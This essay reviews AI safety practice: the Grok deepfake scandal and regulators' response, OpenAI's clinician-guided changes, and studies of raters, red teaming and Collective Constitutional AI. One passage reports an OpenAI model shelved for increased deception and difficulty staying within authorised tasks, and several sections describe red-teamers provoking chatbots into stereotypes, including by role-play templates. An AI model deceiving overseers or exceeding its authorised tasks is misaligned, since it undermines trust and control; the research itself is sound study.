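Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, reports emerged in late 2025 that people were using it to "undress" women and children in photographs, and the resulting images spread across X.

The danger was well known by then. Participants in Kelley and colleagues' workshops had discussed teenagers using "nudification" apps, and the British regulator Ofcom had already fined one such site for its weak age checks. Anyone reviewing a picture-editing tool before launch could have tested whether it would undress an adult volunteer in a photo. It is less clear whether anyone at xAI or X did so, or who approved the feature. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January. One of the legal duties it said it would examine was to update the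 assessment of risks to users before making any significant change to the service. If X failed to do this, it broke a legal requirement to do safety work early.

Ofcom first contacted X on 5 January, and by 15 January X reported that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this was illegal. X could evidently introduce some restriction within days, which makes it harder to argue that doing so before launch would have been too expensive. But the promise did not cover people in places without such a law, and it could do nothing about pictures that users had already saved.

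In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform despite the restriction. Because restrictions are easier to announce than to make work, outsiders need some way to check whether they are working.

Outsiders could investigate Grok more easily than most chatbots because people often asked it for pictures in public posts, which researchers could collect, rather than in private conversations. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* cites a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok.

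Regulators have been slower than the press, and Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation into X in mid-October 2026. It must give X a provisional decision and a chance to reply before it can make a final one. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has also considered whether xAI, as the provider of Grok, may have broken the law. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office has opened an investigation as well.

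Outsiders cannot tell whether X and xAI lacked a warning or ignored one without knowing what people at the companies said before the launch. X had earlier cut its trust and safety staff, and a larger team might have foreseen the problem. But that might not have been enough to prevent it, since Meta's staff foresaw their company's problem and could not stop it.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

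On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

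The warning about GPT-4o came from a few testers who had a feeling they could not quite explain. The warning about GPT-6.1 was harder to dismiss because OpenAI had a standard and a test, and the model failed the test. The decision is also consistent with OpenAI's May 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. But the promise may not have been the reason, because other things had changed in those 16 months, such as the models' abilities and public attention to AI risk.

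OpenAI ran its alignment tests on GPT-6.1 before release but late in development, after it had trained the model. It had to cancel the planned launch. Because the public never used GPT-6.1, nobody can count the harm that the cancellation prevented. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month. OpenAI's own staff ran the tests, so the case is not evidence about consulting outsiders.

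### What individual cases can prove

Cases like these can show that a warning existed, who received it and whether the company acted on it. They can also disprove some general claims, because one counterexample is enough. The Meta case, for example, disproves the claim that companies release harmful products only because no one inside foresees the harm.

But these cases cannot show how often early safety work prevents harm, because the public mostly hears about failures. Suppose testers express doubts about 100 updates, ten of which have a serious fault. If the company releases all 100, ten scandals will follow, and journalists will find an ignored warning behind each one. The testers will seem to have always been right, even though 90 of their warnings were false alarms. If the company holds back all 100 instead, there will be no scandals, and no one outside will know that ten of the delays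 were worthwhile.

OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update is hard to judge. In hindsight the testers had noticed something important, but OpenAI does not say how often testers feel that a model is slightly off and nothing bad happens. The warning was nearly useless if they feel this about every update, but releasing the update was reckless if they had felt it only once before. A company could find out how often this happens by recording every tester's concerns before each release and comparing them with what happened later, including for releases that went well.

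The available evidence also depends on who chose to publish it. New Mexico's lawyers wanted documents that made Meta look bad, while Anthropic had an incentive to pick examples in which its precautions worked. OpenAI published two accounts of the same update three days apart, and comparing them shows how much a company can leave out without writing anything false.

Even with a complete record, we would have to guess what would have happened if a company had acted differently. If Meta had introduced parental controls in 2024, some parents would never have turned them on. Some teenagers would have gone to another company's chatbot, and many already knew such products. Markey cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The controls might still have protected many children, but we cannot work out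 how many from the internal messages.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI worked with clinicians to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and on 27 October 2025 it published measurements from before and after the change. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part in this work. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, while others analysed or rated the model's answers or gave general advice. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them to train the model and measure the results. It also had outside experts review its definitions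 and policies. The updated version of GPT-5 went live on 3 October.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 500 million weekly users it had reported in April, that would be 750,000 people.

OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its guides in real conversations became 65 per cent less common for severe mental health symptoms and for self-harm, and about 80 per cent less common for emotional reliance. Separately, clinicians read more than 1,800 responses to difficult messages and judged that the new model gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 52 per cent fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance.

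The most dramatic figures come from automated tests, in which another AI model graded the answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October version with the one from 15 August:

| Test | August version, per cent acceptable | October version, per cent acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
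| Self-harm, user wants instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |

The tests on mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when OpenAI released the August version, so the company ran them on it afterwards. In April, it had also released a model without a standard test for an important fault, sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests probably exaggerate the improvement, because the company deliberately chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose two equally good models each answer a random fifth of difficult messages badly. If a tester collects 1,000 messages that the older model got wrong, the newer one will answer about 800 of them well. This effect may explain part of the rise from 27 to 93 per cent, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. On the older self-harm tests, which were also meant to be hard, failures fell by a little under half, compared with 90 per cent on the new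 mental health test.

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with the August version of GPT-5, so their figures include every difference between two generations of models. OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had produced each answer. They also disagreed fairly often. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer between 71 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. When psychiatrists disagree about the right response to a delusion, a developer has to choose whose judgement to follow.

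The results show that the model changed and that clinicians preferred its answers, but not how much of the change was due to the clinicians. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It had no independent control group, such as a copy of the model trained at the same time on answers written by its own staff. An outside team could have given both copies the same new messages and asked clinicians who had not helped with the training to judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

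All these figures describe what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the people reading it, such as whether they called a helpline or recovered. The people OpenAI consulted were professionals, and patients might have objected to different things. Someone who has lived through psychosis may know better than a psychiatrist which sentence would have made them end the chat. OpenAI is now defending lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, and its statement about them asks people to reserve judgement while the courts establish the facts. The proceedings may produce evidence about individual users that the company's tests cannot provide.

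Some other results were slightly worse after the update, though differences this small may be due to chance. The share of acceptable answers on extremism fell from 93.3 to 92.5 per cent, and wrong answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49 to 52 per cent.

The clinicians' work came late, when GPT-5 was already in use. But OpenAI has said it will add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. If it does, the next development team will have a way to measure these problems before release, which the team behind the August version lacked.

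## Does it matter who builds, rates and tests a model?

OpenAI chose its clinicians for their knowledge of mental illness. Many people who call for wider participation argue that participants' backgrounds matter too. They expect engineers with similar backgrounds to overlook the same faults, a narrow pool of raters to train a model to suit people like themselves, and testers to miss prejudices they have never faced. Researchers have tested all three ideas, mostly by comparing people of different genders, races and political views.

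### Do mixed teams build fairer models?

The most direct evidence on builders comes from an experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked each of about 400 machine-learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most were on a university training course and did the work as a graded assignment, and the rest were more experienced freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

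The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first received training data from which some kinds of people were more likely than others to be missing. A company's own records have this flaw if they cover only the people it hired. The second received data without the flaw. The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language guide to correcting for the missing people. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good predictions. To check for discrimination, they gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

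The flawed data caused most of the bias. Better data reduced it, and a third of the benefit came from a change in the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with better data worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards. Cowgill and colleagues attribute this to each extra hour of work achieving more. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias. But most engineers who received the guide ignored its advice, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

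Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by female or minority engineers, or by engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test about gender and careers. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about those groups. Still, it counts against the simple idea that a company can make a model fairer by hiring people who are less prejudiced or who belong to the groups the model might harm.

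The researchers did find that people from the same group tended to make similar errors, and this was clearest for gender. Two men were more likely to be wrong about the same applicants than a man and a woman were.

That gives a company a reason to prefer mixed teams even if no member is better than the others. Suppose two engineers make equally good predictions, and each engineer's errors have a variance of σ² (the average squared error, if the errors centre on zero). If the company averages the two predictions, the variance of the error becomes σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the engineers' errors (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated).

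If σ² is 1, averaging reduces the variance to 0.9 for two engineers who think alike (with an invented correlation of 0.8) and to 0.7 for two who think differently (with an invented correlation of 0.4). The second pair gains three times as much from working together, although all four engineers are equally good.

Averaging two engineers' predictions reduces only the errors that differ between them. If flawed data leads both to underrate women by five points, the average will also be five points too low, so a mixed team still needs better data. Averaging can also hurt when one engineer is much less accurate. Even if their errors are unrelated, the average is worse than the better engineer's predictions alone once the other's error variance is more than three times as large.

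It is less clear how to apply this to a chatbot. The engineers in the experiment each wrote a separate program, so the researchers could average the results. A chatbot company usually trains one model, and its engineers talk to each other as they work, which may make their mistakes more alike. The company could keep some of the benefit by having people work separately first. For example, two employees could each list ways someone might trick the chatbot into revealing a home address, and compare lists only after both had finished. Gender may not be the best basis for choosing pairs. If the company has records of what each reviewer has missed, it can check directly whose mistakes overlap.

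### Do raters from different groups disagree?

Raters can influence a model more directly than most engineers do, because post-training shapes the model's behaviour using their judgements. Developers commonly ask three to five people to rate each item, then settle on a single label. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item to see how much people disagree about safety, in *DICES Dataset*.

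Researchers recruited 123 Americans of different ages and races to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. A "yes" to any question counted as a judgement that the conversation was unsafe. After removing 19 people for careless work, the researchers had 104 ratings of every conversation.

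A trust and safety expert at Google had also labelled each conversation, and other experts had checked the label. The expert and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed on 34 per cent of the conversations. The expert rated 30 per cent of all conversations unsafe when the majority rated them safe, and the reverse happened for 4 per cent.

Google would have let more conversations through if it had replaced its experts with a majority vote of ordinary people, so consulting more people doesn't always make a model more cautious. But the experts' labels are not a measure of harm. The experts also write Google's rating guidelines, which cover matters such as brand endorsements, and an ordinary person may see no danger in a chatbot recommending a brand of shoes.

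*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) cites an analysis of the DICES ratings in which White men were more likely to call a conversation safe, while Latino and multiracial raters were more likely to call one unsafe.

A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose one group makes up 10 per cent of a company's raters, and everyone in it finds a certain answer unsafe while everyone else finds it harmless. If the company picks three raters at random and follows the majority, it will label the answer unsafe only if at least two of the three belong to the group, which happens less than 3 per cent of the time. Raising the group's share of the pool to 25 per cent increases this to only about 16 per cent. Recruiting more varied raters therefore achieves little if majority votes still override most of the minority's ratings.

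### Does keeping the disagreement make a safer model?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to questions about gender, scoring every answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 scores for 1,761 answers. People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85 per cent of the time.

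Some of the disagreement was between groups. The odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower for men than for women, so if 40 per cent of women called an answer toxic, about 35 per cent of men would. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27 per cent higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44 per cent higher for Black participants than for White ones. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by race or politics, and Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scores. People within each group also disagreed a good deal.

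The researchers then trained seven small models on each group's ratings separately. They trained the models directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

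The choice of raters changed the models slightly. This does not show that White people or liberals make better raters. GPT-4o-mini scored the models, and if its scores for emotional awareness happen to match those groups' views more closely, training on their ratings will look like an improvement. Two human experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with them 85 per cent of the time. That suggests there were few obvious mistakes, but it cannot rule out a small bias towards one group's preferences, which could matter because the differences between the groups were also small.

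The researchers got larger effects by changing how they combined the ratings. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models. The label counts are estimates based on the dataset's size and the rate of disagreement.

| Way of combining the ratings | Labels left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
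| Take a majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's judgement | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that including more perspectives makes a model safer. But the models trained on every rating also had about three times as many labels, and the models trained on unanimous ratings had very few labels and improved least. The number of labels might therefore explain much of the ranking.

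The number of labels probably does not explain the whole difference, because averaging left only one label per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. With both methods, a lone objection still has some effect. If two raters give an answer a 1 (strongly disagree that it is toxic) and a third gives it a 5 (strongly agree), a majority vote produces a 1, while the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2. However, averaging does not really preserve disagreement, since the model is trained only on the combined score, which does not show that anyone objected strongly.

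Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment. Each answer had about three raters choosing among five scores, so they could easily give three different ones. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why voting did hardly better than keeping one rater's judgement. A larger panel might have made voting look better. To separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the number of ratings, researchers could compare 5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers with 5,475 single ratings of different answers.

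A similar doubt applies to the finding that ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 per cent more than yes-or-no ratings. The researchers made the yes-or-no set by converting the five-point ratings and leaving out the neutral ones, so it also contained fewer ratings.

The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and most were versions with their safety training removed, which left plenty of toxicity to reduce. A commercial model that already avoids most insults has less room to improve. Every question was about gender, and people may disagree in different ways about medical advice or home addresses. The experiment also did not measure harm to users.

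Even with these doubts, the comparison can help a company decide where to focus. The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Suppose the chatbot company recruits some stalking victims to rate answers about home addresses. If it then takes a majority vote, other raters will usually outvote them, and the model may learn almost nothing from their ratings. The company could instead give their ratings extra weight on this subject, or have someone review every answer that one of them strongly objected to.

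### Do people from the targeted group find more faults?

Personal experience seems useful in red teaming. Someone who has put up with a stereotype for years knows the phrases people use to express it, including the polite ones. In 2024, researchers at Google tested this with people of different races and genders.

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google chatbot that was not an open model. Software wrote each tester's instructions by combining choices such as which rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. Members of the targeted group held half of the conversations targeting that group, and outsiders held the other half. Two raters then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule and explained why. If their judgements differed widely, a third person read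 both explanations and gave another judgement.

Members of the targeted group were more likely than outsiders to judge that the chatbot had produced hate speech (50 per cent versus 41 per cent). The difference for stereotypes (44 per cent versus 41 per cent) was not significant. Only 17 per cent of the conversations were rated by both groups, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations.

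Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A panel with both kinds of rater would probably catch more than a panel with only one, for the same reason that a mixed pair of engineers makes better predictions.

Matching testers to the targeted group made no clear difference to how often their attacks succeeded. Testers from the group got the chatbot to break their assigned rule 26 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for outsiders. When breaking any rule counted as a success, the rates were 41 per cent for testers from the group and 35 per cent for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant. The second result is compatible with a modest advantage for testers from the group, but the experiment does not show that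 people find more faults when they test for prejudice against their own group.

Some testers may find a wider range of faults than others, which a success rate would miss. If one tester finds the same fault ten times and another finds ten different faults in the same number of attempts, their success rates are equal, but the second has told the company far more. Weidinger and colleagues did not count how many distinct faults each kind of tester found. STAR also used doctors and professional fact-checkers to judge conversations in their own fields, but did not report whether they noticed more than other people would have.

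The instructions had a clearer effect than the testers' identity. Gender and race were the main subjects of the STAR conversations, as the researchers had intended. In a separate collection of conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly, about 30 per cent were mainly about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1 per cent of the STAR conversations. The share was even lower in two earlier collections of attacks, one from Anthropic and one from a public contest. STAR's share was low partly because it was aimed at other problems. But people whose job is to attack a chatbot are also unlikely to notice that it gives poor advice to someone asking an ordinary question, whatever their background.

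*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this blind spot is common. It draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who design and evaluate sets of attacks for testing language models, and concludes that the way they think about risk leads them to overlook the context of a conversation, the type of interaction and the particular person using the model. For instance, a set of attacks can show that a chatbot refuses to insult people without testing how it treats a frightened teenager over twenty messages.

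### What does it cost to test for prejudice against oneself?

To red team a model for a prejudice, people prompt it to express that prejudice and then read the output closely. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how this work affects people who are targets of the prejudice. They worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and their graduates report discrimination in hiring and dating.

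Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many based their attempts on their own experience. A private tutor, for example, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and built an attempt around such a parent.

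Participants also objected to answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts. They consistently rated these answers as harmful because the chatbot presented an injustice as something for its victims to put up with. An outsider might have judged the same answers harmless.

Kim and colleagues gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations, negative feelings by 1.0, and awareness of the stigma attached to their universities by 0.71. Participants' regard for their own group fell by 0.47 standard deviations, while their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly. Five of the 20 participants had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some participants said the chatbot seemed to speak for society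 as a whole, which made its insults harder to dismiss than one person's opinion.

These effects appeared even though the researchers took unusual care. They turned away applicants with certain symptoms of trauma, had people with counselling training watch for distress, and promised full payment to anyone who stopped early. A company that took fewer precautions might do more damage. But the researchers did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted. They also had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from reading abuse of any kind.

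Most participants nevertheless described the experience as worthwhile. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Several were proud of having exposed a fault, and many said they would trust chatbots less in future. A company would be patronising to exclude such people for their own good, but it should tell them what the work involves and pay them more than their time alone would warrant.

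The Korean study does not show that its participants found more faults than others would have. One participant argued that people who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask such searching questions. That may be true, but the study included no outsiders for comparison. The researchers also gave participants attack templates, such as asking the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, which outsiders could have used too. Participants judged their own success, so even comparing their success rate with another study's would mean little.

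Taken with STAR, the findings suggest that a company could have people outside the targeted group carry out most of the attacks and ask members of the group to judge a sample of the results. Members had a measurable effect when they judged hate speech, but no clear advantage in provoking it. They would still have to read unpleasant material, but they would not have to spend an hour arguing for their own inferiority. Those who wanted to take part in the attacks could still volunteer.

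Involving people with relevant experience may matter more when a harm depends on practical knowledge, such as the pretexts a refuge worker has heard about. Neither study tested that kind of knowledge. Almost everyone knows racial and gender stereotypes, including people they don't target, which may be why outsiders did so well in STAR.

### Can a model stand in for varied raters?

Recruiting a hundred raters from different backgrounds is slow and expensive, while a language model can rate thousands of conversations in an afternoon. Developers already use models to produce ratings for training and to grade test results, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. If a model could also predict how different groups would react, a company might need far fewer human raters.

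Movva and colleagues tested this on the 350 DICES conversations. They gave GPT-4 instructions similar to those the human raters had received and compared its ratings with theirs. GPT-4 came closer to the average human rating than about four in five individual raters did.

GPT-4 still disagreed with people in consistent ways. It called 27 conversations safe that most humans called unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given innocuous advice about a subject such as health, money or relationships, which people apparently thought it should not do. GPT-4 called another 21 conversations unsafe that most humans called safe, usually because the chatbot had made a biased remark that most people did not mind, or had not objected firmly enough to a user's prejudice.

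A model can also agree with the average rating without representing the range of people who gave it. Suppose 90 of 100 raters find an answer harmless and 10 find it threatening. A model that calls the answer harmless is close to the average, but its rating leaves out the minority's view, which a company would recruit varied raters to learn.

Movva and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to predict whether White raters or those from another group (Black, Asian or Latino) would find a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions had almost no relationship to the real differences. The researchers also checked whether GPT-4's own ratings were closer to some groups than to others, but the dataset was too small to tell. They did find that people of the same race and gender often varied as much in their agreement with GPT-4 as the whole pool of raters did. A company that picks one rater from each group,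 human or simulated, should not assume that this person represents the rest of that group.

The more recent *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It introduces Demo-SafetyBench, a collection of 43,050 prompts based largely on DICES, each paired with a description of a person, such as a young Asian woman with a college education. Three models rated how safe each prompt was given that description. GPT-4o did best, with high reliability (0.87, where 1 is perfect) and a low "demographic sensitivity" of 0.12. Naseem and colleagues take this to show that models can evaluate safety for a varied population cheaply and robustly.

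The low sensitivity is weak support for that conclusion. It appears to mean that a model's ratings barely changed when the description did. A stand-in for varied raters should give different ratings when the groups disagree, even though consistency would be desirable in a judge meant to treat everyone alike. A program that ignored the descriptions would have a sensitivity of zero. The project collected no new human ratings, so its results can't show whether the models changed their answers in the right cases. The models also rated users' questions rather than a chatbot's answers, although much of the disagreement in DICES was about the answers.

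One cheap compromise would be to have a model rate every conversation and send people only those on which groups are likely to disagree. The chatbot company could then save its refuge workers' time for the difficult requests. But this works only if the model can predict where people will disagree, which GPT-4 could not do.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model may do much better. The DICES ratings are public, so researchers could easily repeat the test, but a good result would be hard to interpret because a newer model may have been trained on the ratings. A fair test needs new conversations and new ratings from people in each group. The company would have to keep collecting both, since people's views of what is acceptable change.

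## How is public input turned into model behaviour, and does the model change?

Raters influence a model by judging individual answers, and the developer decides how to use their ratings. A developer can also ask members of the public what rules a model should follow, then train it on their replies. Anthropic tried this in 2023 and OpenAI tried a version of it in 2025, each with about 1,000 people. Anthropic's researchers trained two models that differed only in their rules, so their experiment is better evidence of how the rules affect a model. We can learn more about how a developer decides what to adopt from OpenAI's experiment, because the company set out which of the public's wishes it accepted and rejected.

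### Collecting rules from a thousand Americans

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that replaces some human ratings with AI judgments based on a written list of principles, the constitution. The model produces two answers to a request, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. Training then uses these choices much as it would use human raters' choices.

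*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles from the public. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race because its software did not track race. The researchers turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, and those people may have different worries about AI.

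Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that participants were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They could not discuss the statements with each other. Everyone had to vote 30 times before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, because people in trial runs without examples had been confused about what to propose.

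Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant (the paper gives the average as 34, which does not match its totals). The researchers kept 275 statements. They removed duplicates, insults and anything too garbled to understand, and rewrote others, so that "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." They also removed requests that a constitution could not satisfy, such as one that the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. That was a sensible reason to leave the statement out of the training, but the participant was asking for a different product, which the exercise was not designed to consider.

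### Choosing which statements become rules

If the researchers had simply kept the most popular statements, a large group could have outvoted a small one every time. They used a score called group-aware consensus instead. Software compares everyone's votes, places people who vote alike close together on a map, and divides the map into opinion groups. In this case it found two. The score for a statement *s* is

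GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

where P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with the statement, and the symbol ∏ means multiplying these probabilities together for all the groups. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

Suppose 80 per cent of participants belong to one group and 20 per cent to another. In the large group, 95 per cent agree with a statement, but in the small group only half do. The score is the product of the two agreement rates, 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. The cut-off in this experiment was 0.723, so the statement would not have become a rule, even though overall support is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86 per cent.

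If one of two groups supports a statement unanimously, the statement still needs at least 72.3 per cent support in the other. If both groups support it equally, it needs just over 85 per cent in each. Group size makes no difference, so the small group can block a rule as easily as the large one, but it cannot get its own rules adopted alone. If the percentages in the example were reversed, with 95 per cent support in the small group and 50 per cent in the large one, the score would still be 0.475.

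The formula also protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose ten of the 1,002 participants had been stalked, and all ten rejected a statement that the chatbot should answer any question if the answer is public. If they voted like other people on everything else, the software would not put them in a group of their own, and their objections would barely affect the score. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85.1 per cent support in each of two groups would pass, but if the software had divided the same people into three groups, each with that level of support, the score would have dropped to 0.62.

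Scores for small groups are also uncertain. If all the votes went to the 275 surviving statements, each received about 139 on average. A group with a fifth of the participants would have cast about 28 of those, and a percentage based on 28 votes can easily be 10 points too high or too low.

The researchers set the cut-off by matching the length of Anthropic's constitution, not by deciding how much agreement a rule should need. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be about the same length so that the training method would work on both without changes. The last idea scored 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. If Anthropic's constitution had been twice as long, statements with less agreement would also have become rules.

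Three people then merged similar statements so that an idea suggested by several people would count only once. The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They gave every instruction equal weight and did not say which should take priority when two conflicted.

Participants agreed with each other more than one might expect. Huang and colleagues scored each statement's divisiveness as 1 minus the gap between the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed. The median score was 0.25, which is the score of a statement that 87.5 per cent of people agree with and 12.5 per cent disagree with. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that public participation might overcome partisan divisions.

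Some of this agreement may be due to vague wording. Almost anyone can support a rule that a chatbot should respect privacy, but the rule does not settle whether it should help someone who needs to serve court papers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Companies deal with this partly by including examples in their specifications. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to give out an official's office number but not a personal one, and shows it refusing to collect the home addresses of a company's employees.

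### Training two models that differ only in their rules

About half the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on being impartial, showing all sides of an issue, and making answers easy to understand, including for people with disabilities. Most of the public's principles described good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on avoiding bad behaviour. Anthropic had drawn its principles from sources including the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and trust and safety practice.

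The researchers trained one model on each constitution, keeping the pretraining data, human ratings of helpfulness, requests and number of training steps the same. OpenAI's work with clinicians lacked such a comparison, because the new model differed from the old one in many ways.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, per cent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
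| School mathematics, per cent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured this with BBQ, a set of questions that leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might mention a man and a woman at a meeting and ask which is the secretary. A biased model relies on the stereotype instead of answering that it cannot tell. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested, and the gap was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution specifically mentioned.

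Another test compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans of different political views. Although its rules came from a sample of Americans, the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the public's rules about impartiality made the model decline to give an opinion more often, which few people do in a survey. If so, the change may be what the participants wanted, since someone can have strong political views and still not want a chatbot to have any.

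The same habit might explain part of the improvement on BBQ, where declining to judge is the right answer. A model that had become more willing to say "I can't tell" would do better on all nine dimensions, even if its stereotypes had not changed. The researchers did not test this explanation.

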